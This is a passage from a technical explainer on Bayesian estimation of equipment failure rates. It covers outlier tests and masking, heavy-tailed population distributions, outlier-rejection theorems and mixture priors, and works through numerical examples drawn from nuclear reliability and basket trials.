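That comparison uses a *Bayes factor*, the probability of the data under one model divided by their probability under another. *Bayesian tests and model diagnostics in conditionally independent hierarchical models* (Albert and Chib, 1997) shows how to compute Bayes factors for whether units are exchangeable and whether outliers exist, and illustrates this with a set of binomial probabilities.

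Unlike a p-value, a Bayes factor requires the analyst to specify what an outlying unit would be like. In the running example, two failures in two years have a probability of 0.0205 for an ordinary unit and 0.27 for a unit that fails once a year, so the Bayes factor is about 13 in favour of the higher rate. If the analyst instead assumes only that an outlying unit's rate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 a year, the same record favours an ordinary unit by about four to one, because most rates in that range would produce far more than two failures. Marshall and Spiegelhalter preferred p-values for general use because they did not think it feasible to specify such alternatives for every kind of hierarchical model.

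### Outlying units that hide one another

Leaving out one unit works well if there is only one outlier. If there are two or more, the outliers still in the fit can widen the estimated population distribution enough to make the one being tested look ordinary, a problem statisticians call *masking*.

In a variant of the group of ten, eight units have had one failure each in ten years and two have had 20 each. To test one of the bad units, the analyst fits the population to the other nine, which include the second bad unit. Moment matching gives a = 0.26 and b = 0.84 years, and the p-value is about 0.03, or 0.3 after a Bonferroni correction. The second bad unit gets the same result, so the analyst flags neither. When the group had only one bad unit, that unit's p-value was about one in 70 trillion.

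The Bristol data show the same mechanism. Marshall and Spiegelhalter converted the 12 hospitals' p-values to standard normal scores and added up their squares, which should come to about 12 if the p-values are independent and the model is right. The total was 13.0, but Bristol contributed about 8.4 of it and the other 11 hospitals less than 5 between them. Bristol was in the comparison group when they tested each of those 11. When they tested Leicester, the estimated standard deviation between hospitals (in the log odds of death) was 0.44, compared with 0.19 when they left out Bristol. A second hospital with a moderately high death rate could easily have escaped notice.

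An analyst can look for masking by leaving out units in pairs or larger sets. In the example above, leaving out the two bad units together shows that both are outliers. But ten units form 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, so this search requires many more tests.

Plummer (2025), in *Bayesian Measures of Leverage and Influence*, describes how to look for outliers without refitting the model. An observation's *influence* is how much the fitted model changes when the observation's weight changes slightly. Plummer measures it by the variance of the observation's log-likelihood across the plausible parameter values. *Leverage* is the influence expected of an observation in that position, regardless of its actual outcome. Plummer expresses each as a share of the total and divides influence by leverage. A high ratio suggests an outlier.

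The ratio can reveal cases that the separate measures miss. In data on 2,835 abalone, a kind of shellfish, Plummer found one animal with far too little meat for its weight, although neither its influence nor its leverage stood out. Checking observations one at a time still fails when outliers mask one another, as Plummer shows with an artificial data set that contains ten outliers together. The remedy is to examine how the influences of different observations vary together, because a group of outliers tends to pull the fit in the same direction. The method requires only one fit, but Plummer's examples are regressions, and how well it would find two bad plants among ten remains to be tested.

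### How often the test finds a bad unit

Even without masking, a record may be too short to reveal a bad unit. Suppose a unit has a true rate of one failure a year, ten times the average, and the analyst knows the running example's population exactly. The threshold is the smallest count with a p-value below 0.05. The last two columns use 0.005, the Bonferroni significance level for ten units.

| Exposure (years) | Failures needed at 5% | False-flag rate for ordinary units | Probability of flagging the bad unit | Failures needed when testing ten units | Probability of flagging the bad unit |
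|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.007 | 0.26 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.023 | 0.59 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.88 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.045 | 0.99 | 7 | 0.87 |

If the analyst tests only one suspected unit and that unit is bad, the test misses it about three times in four after one year and about two times in five after two. An analyst who tests all ten units needs about five years of records for a better-than-even chance of finding the bad one. These figures overstate the test's power, because in practice the analyst also has to estimate the population. Ferkingstad and colleagues note that nobody had yet systematically studied the power of their version of the test.

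Less extreme units are harder to detect. At the 5% level, a unit with three times the average rate has a 12% chance of being flagged after two years and a 35% chance after ten.

A unit with no failures can never be flagged as too risky, because every possible count is at least zero and its p-value is therefore 1. The bad unit has a 37% chance of having no failures in its first year and a 14% chance of having none in its first two. A single failure triggers a flag only if it occurs within about the first six months of operation. The test therefore offers almost no protection against the rarest and most serious kinds of failure until several have happened.

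### What to do with a flagged unit

A flag is a reason to investigate the unit, but the cause may not be high risk. Two of the abalone that stood out in Plummer's analysis had heights that looked impossible, probably because of recording errors. The equivalent for a plant might be a miscounted failure or the wrong number of operating hours.

Sometimes the test flags a unit because the model is wrong. Ferkingstad and colleagues analysed 11 years of counts of low-weight births in the US state of Georgia, and the test flagged the last two years. They concluded that they needed to amend their assumption of a straight-line trend. A warning can also be harmless. In a study of childhood respiratory illness around Huddersfield, England, Scheel and colleagues got warnings for areas at the edge of the map and traced them to a lack of data there.

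Automatic deletion would bias the estimates for the units that remain. Suppose every unit comes from the running example's population, and the analyst deletes those with two or more failures in two years. She loses only 2.3% of the units, but the average failure rate among the rest is 0.077 a year instead of 0.1, so her predictions for new units would be 23% too low.

It is safer to fit the model with and without the flagged units and compare the results. Marshall and Spiegelhalter did this with vaccination data on 106 children, four of whom had unusual changes in antibody levels over time. Removing the four changed the estimated average slope only from −1.07 to −1.12. If the results differ and the investigation finds a physical reason, such as a different design or poor maintenance, the analyst can estimate the flagged unit separately and leave it out of the fit for the others. If she finds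 no reason, she can keep the unit in the group and give the population distribution a heavier tail, an option Marshall and Spiegelhalter mention.

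## Heavy-tailed population distributions

An analyst who keeps an outlying unit in the group can choose a population distribution that makes such units less surprising. A *heavy-tailed population* assigns appreciable probability to rates far from the centre, where the gamma distribution assigns very little. With a heavy enough tail, shrinkage weakens as a unit's record moves away from the group, and the analyst doesn't have to identify the outlying unit in advance.

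### Why a heavier tail weakens the shrinkage

A unit's record can lie far from the centre of the population because its true rate is extreme, or because its rate is fairly ordinary and chance produced an extreme record. Under Bayes' theorem, the estimate depends on how rare such units are relative to such chance deviations. If the probabilities of extreme rates and of chance deviations fall off at a similar pace, neither explanation comes to dominate, and the estimate stays part-way between the record and the centre however extreme the record is. If the population's tail falls off more slowly, chance eventually becomes the less likely explanation as records get more extreme, and the estimate moves towards the unit's own record.

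Suppose a normally distributed measurement has a standard error of 1 and lies 10 from the centre of a normal population with variance 1. The estimate is then 5 from the centre. In *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, Pericchi and Pérez (2025) compare the normal with two heavier-tailed populations that have the same quartiles. The double exponential density falls exponentially with distance, and the Cauchy density falls only as one over the distance squared. The double exponential gives an estimate of about 9.0 and the Cauchy about 9.8. If the measurement were 20 from the centre, the estimate would be 10 under the normal, 19.0 under the double exponential and 19.9 under the Cauchy. As the distance increases, the pull towards the centre therefore grows in proportion under the normal, levels off under the double exponential, and shrinks towards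 zero under the Cauchy.

Widening a normal population is no substitute for using a heavy-tailed one, because it reduces the shrinkage of every unit by the same proportion, as Pericchi and Pérez point out. The gamma fitted to all ten units in the earlier example had this fault. Near the centre, the two heavier-tailed populations shrink estimates slightly more than the normal does.

Pericchi and Pérez also show that making the tail heavier is equivalent to changing what the analyst minimises. A Cauchy population with ordinary squared error gives the same estimates as a normal population with squared errors weighted more heavily when the true value is far from the centre. An analyst could therefore adopt a heavy tail because she thinks extreme units are common, or because she cares more about estimating them accurately. On the baseball data, their Cauchy models shrank the extreme players' estimates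 less and reduced the prediction error by up to 7%.

### The log-Student model

Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh apply this idea to failure rates. In their model, the logarithm of each unit's rate follows a Student t distribution with centre m, scale s and n degrees of freedom, so the median rate is e^m. The degrees of freedom control how heavy the tails are. With n = 1 the distribution is Cauchy, and as n grows it approaches a normal distribution. In that limit the rates themselves are lognormal, a population model that nuclear risk analysts have long used.

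Let d be the distance of a log rate from the centre, measured in scales, so that d = (log λ − m)/s. The most probable log rate for a unit with x failures in exposure T then satisfies

λT = x − w × (log λ − m)/s²

where the weight w is

w = ((n + 1)/n) / (1 + d²/n)

The left-hand side is the number of failures expected at the estimated rate. The last term is the pull towards the centre, expressed in failures. Under a lognormal population, w is always 1, so the pull keeps growing with distance. With n = 5, w is 1.2 at the centre, 1.0 one scale away, 0.67 at two and 0.29 at four. Far from the centre, w falls faster than the distance grows, so the pull weakens.

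The equation has no explicit solution, so Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh take a single step of Newton's method, starting from the unit's own-record estimate. The result is a weighted average, on the log scale, of the own-record estimate and the centre m. The weight on the centre is the shrinkage factor:

(w/s²) / (x + w/s²)

Suppose a unit has had two failures, the scale is 0.5, and the unit's own-record estimate is four scales above the centre, a distance of 2 on the log scale. It is then e², or 7.4, times the typical rate. Under a lognormal population the shrinkage factor is 4/(2 + 4), or 0.67, and the shrunken estimate is 1.9 times the typical rate. With n = 5 the weight is 1.2/4.2, or 0.29. The shrinkage factor falls to 1.14/3.14, or 0.36, and the shrunken estimate rises to 3.6 times the typical rate.

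The shortcut exaggerates the difference because it evaluates w at the own-record rate, where w is small. Any estimate closer to the centre has a larger w and so a stronger pull. In this example the pull can reach 2.7 failures, and the unit has had only two. An exact calculation of the mean gives 2.2 times the typical rate for the log-Student population and 1.65 times for the lognormal. The heavier tail has a clearer effect on the chance that the unit's true rate is more than four times the typical one, which rises from about 2% with the lognormal to about 10% with the log-Student.

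A small weight may also be a sign that the model needs changing, as Gaver (1985) suggests in *Discrepancy-Tolerant Hierarchical Poisson Event-Rate Analyses*, an earlier version of the same approach.

### The logistic-Cauchy prior

When failures are counted per demand, the unknown is a probability p, which cannot exceed 1. *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA* (Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros, 2010) describes a heavy-tailed prior for this case (PSA is probabilistic safety assessment). The log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], follow a Cauchy distribution whose centre and scale are the mean and standard deviation of the log-odds under a conventional beta distribution. For a pump with a mean failure probability of 0.001, the centre is −8.2, which corresponds to a median failure probability of about 0.0003, and the scale is 2.2.

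Kelly and colleagues compare this prior to a switch. It mildly influences the estimate when the record agrees with it, but behaves almost like a uniform distribution when the two conflict, so that the record determines the result. For a pump tested 50 times, the switch happens between one failure and two.

The version for failures over time puts the Cauchy distribution on log λ. Under the running example's gamma population (a = 2, b = 20 years), log λ has a mean of −2.57 and a standard deviation of 0.80. The matching Cauchy population therefore has a median rate of 0.076 failures a year. For a unit with two years of exposure, the two populations give these estimates:

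| Failures in 2 years | Own-record estimate | Gamma population | Log-Cauchy population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.32 | 2.20 |

The change is large, though more gradual than a switch. With the log-Cauchy population, the unit with two failures in two years and a true rate of 1.0 has an estimate of 0.59, more than three times the gamma estimate. The drawback is that estimates for some ordinary units also rise. About 15% of units from the gamma population would have exactly one failure in two years, and the log-Cauchy population raises their estimates by about three quarters.

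### Theorems about the outlying unit's own estimate

Most of the theory concerns *global-local* priors, which combine one scale shared by the group with a separate scale for each unit. The shared scale pulls estimates towards the centre, except for units with a large local scale. The best-known example for normally distributed measurements is the *horseshoe* prior, whose local scales follow the positive half of a Cauchy distribution.

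*Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (Bhadra and Polson, 2026) explains that the horseshoe is named after the distribution of the fraction by which it pulls a measurement toward the centre. When the shared scale and the measurement variance are both 1, this distribution is U-shaped, with peaks at 0 and 1. Before seeing any data, the analyst in effect expects each unit to be either almost fully separate or almost fully pooled. Bhadra and Polson prove that for a measurement with variance D at a large distance r from the centre, the horseshoe estimate falls short of the measurement by only about 2D/r. With a normal population, the gap would be proportional to r.

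Hamura and colleagues extend global-local priors to counts. They keep the gamma population but replace its rate b with b/u, where each unit has its own local scale u. A gamma population acts like an imaginary earlier record added to each unit's data, and the replacement changes that record's exposure from b years to b/u. A surprisingly high count makes large values of u more plausible, which shortens the imaginary exposure and gives the imaginary record less weight. In the plain gamma-Poisson model, u is fixed at 1, so the imaginary exposure stays at b years whatever the count.

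Their main theorem gives the limit of the gap between estimate and count, which must be zero for tail robustness, for a unit with one unit of exposure. If π(u) is the density of the local scale, then

(estimate − count) → 1 + ξ, where ξ is the limit of u π′(u)/π(u) as u grows

If the density falls as u^−(1+γ), then ξ is −(1 + γ) and the estimate ends up γ failures below the count. An inverse-gamma distribution for u has this kind of tail, so it is approximately tail-robust when γ is small. Exact tail-robustness needs ξ = −1, which usually means a density that falls as 1/u. No probability distribution can have that tail, because the area under it is infinite. Hamura and colleagues therefore propose an "extremely heavy-tailed" prior whose density falls as 1/(u (log u)^(1+γ)). The logarithm makes the area finite, and the gap between the estimate and the count still goes to zero.

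This is a strict standard. They show that if the gap only has to vanish as a fraction of the count, almost any distribution for u that gives some probability to every positive value is enough. For a unit with a hundred failures, it hardly matters whether the estimate is half a failure below the count or equal to it, so letting u vary is more important than which of these distributions it follows.

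### Theorems about the other units

Tail robustness protects the outlying unit's own estimate. A separate set of theorems covers how the outlier distorts estimates for the rest of the group. These theorems use a *mixed Poisson* model, in which each unit's rate is an ordinary rate multiplied by a random factor η. The ordinary rates depend on parameters that all the units share, such as the centre of the population, and η accounts for the variation that those parameters cannot explain.

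A model of this kind has *asymptotic outlier rejection* if, as one unit's count goes to infinity, the posterior distribution of the shared parameters approaches what it would have been without that unit. Hamura, Irie and Sugasawa (2021), in *Robust Hierarchical Modeling of Counts under Zero-inflation and Outliers*, proved that the model has this property when η follows the rescaled beta, a new distribution whose density falls as 1/(η (log η)^(1+b)) for a positive constant b. They also showed that the property does not hold for distributions with lighter tails.

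Pia and Vanhatalo (2026), in *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models*, proved the same result for a log-Student η, which has the same kind of tail. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh had recommended this distribution on practical grounds forty years earlier. The result does not hold for a gamma-distributed η, so an extreme unit keeps its influence on the shared parameters of a gamma-Poisson model.

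The guarantee holds only if the number of ordinary units with at least one failure, plus one, is at least the number of outlying units plus the number of regression coefficients. For a group of ten units with two outliers, whose only regression coefficient is a common centre, at least two of the other eight must have failed at least once. This condition is easy to meet for pumps but not for the rarest accidents.

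The theorem also assumes that the distribution of η is known, including its scale. If the analyst also estimates the scale s of a log-Student population, even an infinitely extreme unit keeps some influence. As its count grows, the probability of its record becomes proportional to sⁿ. With n = 5, doubling s makes the record 32 times as probable, so the unit still pushes the estimate of s upwards, which weakens pooling for every unit. Pia and Vanhatalo mention a similar limitation in ordinary linear regression, where a Student t model with an unknown scale rejects outliers when estimating the location but not the scale.

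Pia and Vanhatalo also show that an error in an explanatory variable can shrink its estimated effect towards zero. Suppose an analyst adjusts pump failure rates for operating temperature, and one pump's recorded temperature is far too high. If that pump has failed at least once, the estimated effect of temperature goes to zero as the recorded temperature goes to infinity, whichever of these distributions η follows. Pia and Vanhatalo fix this with a model in which a small share of records don't depend on the explanatory variables. In 9,009 observations of polar bear numbers, a single satellite error about sea ice changed the standard models' predictions. They predicted a sixfold rise in numbers from the lowest to the highest ice cover without that observation, and a fourfold rise with it.

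### What the theorems leave open for two failures

These results all describe the limit as a count or distance goes to infinity. They do not show how much a model will shrink the estimate for a unit with two failures, or how many failures a unit needs before the limit is a good approximation. Pia and Vanhatalo acknowledge that Bayesian statistics still has no rigorous definition of a moderate outlier and no theory of robustness to one.

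Populations that satisfy the same theorem can give quite different estimates from a short record. The next table gives estimates for the unit with two failures in two years under four populations, all with the same centre and scale for log λ as in the running example.

| Population | Share of units with more than 1 failure a year | Estimated failures a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | 1 in 23 million | 0.18 |
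| Lognormal | 1 in 1,500 | 0.25 |
| Log-Student, n = 5 | 1 in 84 | 0.39 |
| Log-Cauchy (n = 1) | 1 in 10 | 0.59 |

The last two distributions both have tails heavy enough for outlier rejection, but one gives an estimate 50% higher than the other. Two failures are weak evidence, so the estimate depends heavily on how common the analyst assumed such units to be. A heavy tail keeps a bad unit from being ruled out in advance, but it doesn't make up for having so few failures. Hamura and colleagues found the same limitation in their own examples, where their heavy-tailed priors and the gamma prior gave almost identical distributions for the rate when the count was one.

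### The costs of a heavy tail

The value of n is the hardest to choose, because the table shows that it can change the estimate substantially and the data seldom help. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh doubt that anyone could estimate n accurately from scanty data. Ten units, of which one or none is outlying, give almost no information about how often much worse units occur. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh therefore treat n as a tuning constant, set by the analyst to get sensible behaviour, and use n = 5 in their data analyses. In an earlier report, Gaver found n = 4 satisfactory. A careful analyst would report the estimate for several values of n.

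The population mean can also be infinite. This happens for a log-Student population at every finite n, because the rare extreme rates are so large that they dominate the average. It also happens for the inverse-gamma version of the global-local prior when γ is 1 or less. An analyst then cannot fit the population by moment matching or use its mean to predict the failure rate of a new unit. The median still exists, but it cannot replace the mean for a planner who needs the expected number of failures across a fleet.

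A distribution of failure probabilities always has a mean, because probabilities are bounded, but its tail can still be implausible. The logistic-Cauchy prior for the pump implies that about one pump in twelve fails on more than half of its demands. The prior's mean must therefore be above 0.04, although Kelly and colleagues derived it from a beta distribution with a mean of 0.001 and describe the two as having the same mean. The prior may work well for updating one pump's estimate, but it is not a realistic description of real pumps.

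With a heavy-tailed population, the distribution of a unit's rate can also have two peaks, one near the centre of the population and the other near the unit's own record. The mean then falls between them, at a rate that fits neither the population nor the record well. Double peaks seem to be uncommon. In the log-Student example with two failures, s = 0.5 and n = 5, the second peak appears only when the own-record rate is about 150 times the typical one. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh found no double peaks in their data. They evaluate w at the own-record rate, which guarantees a single solution but would hide any second peak.

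For safety work, the most serious drawback of the log-Student model may be that it treats very good records the same way as very bad ones. The weight depends on d², so it is the same for a unit four scales below the centre as for one four scales above. Gaver applied the method to losses of feedwater flow, the water supply to the steam generators or reactor, at 30 nuclear systems with a typical rate of about 2.6 a year. One system had no losses in two years. A nearly lognormal population gave it an estimate of 1.2 a year, while n = 4 gave 0.41. For a system with 35 losses in five years, the estimate rose only from 6.4 to 6.6. These figures come from the approximate formula, which tends to exaggerate the effect, and they depend on Gaver's convention of counting zero failures as a third of a failure. The direction of the change is still worrying, because a system that really loses feedwater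 1.2 times a year has a 9% chance of no losses in two years, and the heavy tail would then give it a much lower estimate.

The global-local prior with inverse-gamma scales largely avoids this problem because its density near zero has the same form as the plain gamma's, and only its upper tail is heavier.

Making every unit's distribution heavy-tailed can be too much when only a few are unusual. Under the rescaled beta distribution with its default settings, more than a fifth of the multipliers η exceed 1,000. When Pia and Vanhatalo used this distribution for the multiplier of every polar bear observation, the estimates varied so widely that the model missed the trends in the data. The problem disappeared when they used a version that Hamura and colleagues proposed, in which most observations have a multiplier of exactly 1 and only the rest draw theirs from the heavy-tailed distribution.

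## Mixture population distributions

Instead of stretching one distribution to cover every unit, an analyst can assume that the units come from two groups. A *mixture population* combines an ordinary group with an outlying one. The *outlier weight* w is the probability, before the analyst sees a unit's record, that the unit belongs to the outlying group. If the rates in the two groups have densities g₀ and g₁, the population density is

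(1 − w) g₀(λ) + w g₁(λ)

### How a record moves a unit between groups

Let the ordinary group be the running example's population (a = 2, b = 20 years). Add an outlying group with a weight of 5%, whose rates follow a gamma distribution with shape 1 and rate 1 year. Its mean is one failure a year, and nine in ten of its members have rates between 0.05 and 3. For a unit with two failures in two years, the calculation has five steps:

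1. Find the probability of the record in each group from the negative binomial formula. It is 0.0205 in the ordinary group and (1/3)(2/3)², or 0.148, in the outlying one.
2. Multiply each probability by the group's weight, which gives 0.95 × 0.0205 = 0.0195 and 0.05 × 0.148 = 0.0074.
3. Divide the outlying group's figure by the total. The unit's probability of being outlying is 0.0074/0.0269, or 28%.
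4. Calculate the pooled estimate within each group. It is (2 + 2)/(20 + 2) = 0.18 if the unit is ordinary and (1 + 2)/(1 + 2) = 1.0 if it is outlying.
5. Average the two estimates, using the probabilities from step 3 as weights: 0.72 × 0.18 + 0.28 × 1.0 = 0.41 failures a year.

The same steps for other records show how quickly the mixture changes its answer:

| Failures in 2 years | Probability of being outlying | Estimate from the gamma alone | Estimate from the mixture |
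|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 28% | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.32 | 1.98 |

With one failure, the mixture barely changes the estimate, whereas the log-Cauchy population raises it to 0.24. With five failures, the two estimates are fairly close, at 1.98 and 2.20. A mixture can therefore raise the estimate less for an ordinary unit that has had a little bad luck, because the mixture's extra probability is in a small separate group.

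Time has a similar effect. If the unit goes on failing once a year, its probability of being outlying is 74% after five years and 96% after ten. Its estimated failure rate is 0.81 after five years and 0.97 after ten, compared with 0.28 and 0.40 from the gamma distribution alone. If it has no more failures after the first two, the probability drops to 3% and the estimate to 0.14 by the tenth year.

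The average of 0.41 lies between two quite different possibilities, and there is only about one chance in nine that the unit's true rate is between 0.3 and 0.5. The 90% interval runs from 0.07 to 1.5, and the probability of a rate above one a year is 12%, compared with less than one in a million under the gamma alone. An analyst would do better to report the 28% and the two estimates behind the average than to report the average alone.

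A mixture also keeps an outlier from distorting the estimates for the other units. In the earlier group of ten, the tenth unit had 20 failures, and under this mixture its probability of being ordinary is about 1 in 270,000. Its estimate is 1.91, and the estimate for each of the other nine is 0.10. If the analyst also fits a and b to the records, each unit affects the fit in proportion to its probability of being ordinary, so the tenth unit has almost no influence on the ordinary group.

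A mixture also reduces masking but does not eliminate it. When two of the ten units had 20 failures, each kept the leave-one-out test from detecting the other. A mixture can fit those records with either a narrow ordinary group and two outliers or one very wide group. At an outlier weight of 5%, the records are about 25 times as probable under the best narrow fit as under the best wide one. At 1%, the two fits are about equally good, because two outliers in ten units are then very improbable under the model.

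The outlying group in this example still has a light tail. For a unit with 20 failures in two years, the mixture gives 7.0 failures a year, which is much closer to the recorded rate of 10 than the plain gamma's 1.0 but still well below it. As the count grows, the mixture's estimate approaches two thirds of the unit's recorded rate. A mixture of gammas therefore lacks the tail robustness of the heavy-tailed populations, unless the analyst gives the outlying group a heavy tail.

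### Good and degraded performance

Two papers introduced this kind of prior to the monitoring of plant equipment, to detect changes in performance over time. A pump with a long good record may have deteriorated recently, and an analyst who relies on its past average will be slow to notice. The mixture has one distribution for good performance and another for degraded performance, and the weight on the degraded distribution is the probability that the pump is now degraded.

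*Mixture priors for Bayesian performance monitoring 1* (Youngblood and Atwood, 2005) keeps both distributions fixed and updates only the weight. It shows that this version is formally equivalent to methods used in signal detection and medical diagnosis. The outlier weight corresponds to a disease's prevalence, and the failure record to a test result.

This analogy brings a trade-off between catching outlying units and avoiding false alarms. In the running example, 50 of 1,000 units would be outlying and 950 ordinary. A rule that flags units with two or more failures in two years would catch 22 outlying units but also flag 22 ordinary ones. Raising the threshold to three failures would cut the false alarms to about three but catch only 15 outlying units.

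The analogy also suggests combining failure counts with inspections, as Youngblood and Atwood propose. Suppose inspectors find a fault that is five times as likely in an outlying unit as in an ordinary one. If faults and failures occur independently within each group, the finding multiplies the odds that the unit is outlying by five. For the unit with two failures, the probability of being outlying rises from 28% to 66%. With so few failures, an inspection could easily provide more information than another year of operation.

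If the analyst updates only the weight in the running example, the estimate can never exceed 1.0, the mean of the outlying group. Five failures in two years then give an estimate of 0.99, compared with 1.98 when the two distributions are updated too. Atwood and Youngblood (2005), in *Mixture priors for Bayesian performance monitoring 2*, avoid this limit by updating both the distributions and the weight, as in the five steps above. They found that the results resemble the prior when there are few failures and change character quickly as failures accumulate, which they consider arguably appropriate for many applications.

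Kelly and colleagues applied a mixture distribution to the pump from their logistic-Cauchy example. They set the chance of a degraded state at 1% and the mean in that state at 0.01, ten times the overall mean, so the mean in the good state has to be 0.00091. They also had to choose the spread of each distribution, which made five parameters in all.

With those parameters, two failures in 50 demands raise the probability that the pump is degraded from 1% to 24%. Three failures raise it to 57% and five to 95%. The estimated failure probability is 0.0074 after two failures, 0.015 after three and 0.031 after five. After ten failures, the estimate is only 0.0575, compared with 0.2 from the pump's own record. The probability that the pump is degraded is by then effectively 100%, and the model shrinks the estimate towards the average for degraded pumps.

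Kelly and colleagues see having to set values for five parameters as a significant practical disadvantage. Atwood and Youngblood also admit that realistic values are not simple to choose, although their own crude methods gave qualitatively good behaviour in examples.

### The contamination prior in the T-Book

Pörn's two-stage model for Nordic plants used a mixture for a different reason, to avoid shrinking a component with an unusual record as strongly as the rest. Pörn did this by adding a diffuse "contamination" gamma to the ordinary gamma population. The model supplies failure rates for the T-Book, a reliability handbook for Nordic nuclear risk assessments. According to *Component Reliability in the T-Book* (Olsson, Persson Sunde and Gudmundsson, 2014), the first edition appeared in 1982 with data from 21 reactor-years, and the seventh, in 2010, drew on 378.

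Cooke objected that the hyperprior already serves the purpose of the diffuse component, because some of the values of a and b that it allows describe very wide populations. Pörn's hyperprior, as set out by Bunea and colleagues, covers every positive value of the population's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). The average of all the gamma distributions it allows has a much heavier tail than any one of them, so a further diffuse component looks redundant. Later versions of the model left it out.

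The objection is sound when the analyst cares about one plant and has few others to compare it with. It is weaker in a large group, because the hyperprior and the contamination component represent different kinds of uncertainty. The hyperprior represents uncertainty about the whole population, since all the units share the same a and b. The contamination component applies to each unit separately, so it allows for an outlier even when the analyst knows the rest of the population well.

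The earlier example, which compared two candidate populations (a single shared rate and a wide gamma), illustrates the difference. There the tenth unit's 20 failures outweighed the nine ordinary records. With 40 ordinary records instead of nine, the combined odds would favour the single rate by more than 500 to 1, and the outlying unit's estimate would fall to about 0.10. Adding more ordinary units would make the outlying one even harder to detect. A contamination component with a fixed weight of 5% would still identify the unit as outlying with near certainty.

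A real hyperprior includes intermediate populations, which would weaken this result. But a single gamma distribution would still have to describe all 41 units.

The T-Book's analysts have since worked on sorting components more finely before pooling, which is another way to keep unlike components apart. Olsson and colleagues describe new pump groups based on plant type, pump type, the liquid pumped, whether the pump runs continuously or stands by, flow and pumping pressure. All but 1.5% of the new groups passed a test for equal failure rates. Olsson and colleagues recommend simply adding up the failures and exposures within most of these groups.

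Sorting works well when the analyst can record the cause of a high rate, such as seawater in the pump, but it misses causes that nobody has recorded. The test offers limited protection because a group passes unless the data show otherwise, so a bad component could easily go undetected. In one illustration, four components had two failures between them, both on a component with a fifth of the total operating time. The standard chi-square approximation gave a p-value of 0.046, but the correct simulated value was 0.119, so the group passed.

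### A separate chance for each unit

The mixtures described so far put all outlying units in one group with one weight. Medical statisticians have a more flexible mixture for *basket trials*, which test one drug on patients with several types of cancer, each type forming a basket. Some baskets have very few patients, which makes pooling attractive, but a basket that differs from the rest can distort the pooled estimates, as an outlying plant can.

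Beat Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed the *exchangeability-nonexchangeability* model, or EXNEX, in 2016. It works with the log-odds θ_k of a response in basket k:

- with probability π_k, θ_k comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², which the exchangeable baskets share
- with probability 1 − π_k, θ_k comes from a normal distribution with mean m_k and variance v_k, which belongs to basket k alone

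For failure rates, θ_k would be the logarithm of unit k's rate and 1 − π_k its outlier weight. *How to Add Baskets to an Ongoing Basket Trial with Information Borrowing* (2024) explains that the model analyses a nonexchangeable basket independently of all the others. The estimate for one outlying plant therefore doesn't draw on data from another. This is sensible if one has a bad batch of valves and the other has poor maintenance, since neither plant's record would then help to predict the other's.

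The separate weights let the analyst use what she knows before seeing the failures. In the running example, she might give a plant with a novel design an outlier weight of 50% and the others 5%. Two failures in two years would then make the novel plant 88% likely to be outlying, with an estimated rate of 0.90 failures a year. The same record at a standard plant would still give an estimate of 0.41, because plants with different weights are not exchangeable.

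This flexibility requires a separate weight, mean and variance for each unit, and a unit has too few failures to determine any of them. *Mixture of Finite Mixtures Model for Basket Trial* (2020) counts this as a weakness of EXNEX and notes that users generally give every basket the same weight by default. *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes* (2024) recommends adapting the weights to the application, which is good advice, but the analyst still has to choose the values.

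A fleet might also contain more than one ordinary group, such as two designs with quite different typical failure rates. A single shared distribution would then fit neither design. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) notes that EXNEX can include several exchangeable groups, but that the weights and priors must then be chosen carefully.

### Fixed and uncertain weights

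An analyst unsure whether the outlier weight should be 5% or 15% may want to give the weight its own probability distribution. The 2020 oncology paper did this for each basket separately, following the original EXNEX paper. Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2023) prove in *On fixed and uncertain mixture prior weights* that adding this distribution does not change the results.

A weight fixed at 5% and an uncertain weight with a mean of 5% give identical estimates. For a given weight w, the prior density of the rate is (1 − w)g₀(λ) + w g₁(λ). This density is linear in w, so averaging over an uncertain w replaces w with its mean.

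A model with fixed weights can still learn, contrary to one complaint, because only the prior weight is fixed. The unit's record still updates the probability that it belongs to each group. In the running example, the probability for one group rose from 5% to 28%.

Neuenschwander and colleagues take their example from a trial in ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Eight earlier trials with 179 placebo patients had suggested a placebo response rate of about 26%. They gave a prior based on these trials a weight of 75% and a uniform distribution the other 25%, then supposed that four of six new placebo patients had responded. The weight on the historical prior fell to 47.5%, and the estimated response rate was 47%, compared with 31% using the historical prior alone. Treating the weight as uncertain, with a mean of 75%, gave the same results to within simulation error.

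The equivalence no longer holds when several units share one unknown weight. Each unit's record is then evidence about how common outliers are, and so about every other unit. If the shared weight has a beta distribution with parameters c and d, its mean is c/(c + d). Once the analyst learns that one unit is outlying, the probability that any other given unit is outlying rises from this mean to (c + 1)/(c + d + 1).

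Suppose the weight in the running example has a beta distribution with c = 1 and d = 19, which has a mean of 5%. If the nine other units in a group of ten are clearly ordinary, the mean falls to 3.4%, and the tenth unit's estimate after two failures in two years is 0.35. If two of the nine are clearly outlying, the mean rises to 10.3% and the estimate to 0.55. With a fixed weight, the estimate would be 0.41 in both cases.

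Whether this sharing is desirable depends on why units go bad. It makes sense if the same operator maintains all ten pumps, but much less sense if the units have nothing in common beyond their type. Neuenschwander and colleagues recommend a shared uncertain weight only when the analyst believes both that the units have equal weights and that one unit's status is informative about another's. They list eight published models with many mixture priors. All eight used uncertain weights, three of them without a stated justification.

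### What one outlier can reveal about its group

The choice of weight matters most when the record is short:

| Outlier weight | Probability of being outlying after 2 failures in 2 years | Estimate after 2 failures | Estimate after 5 failures |
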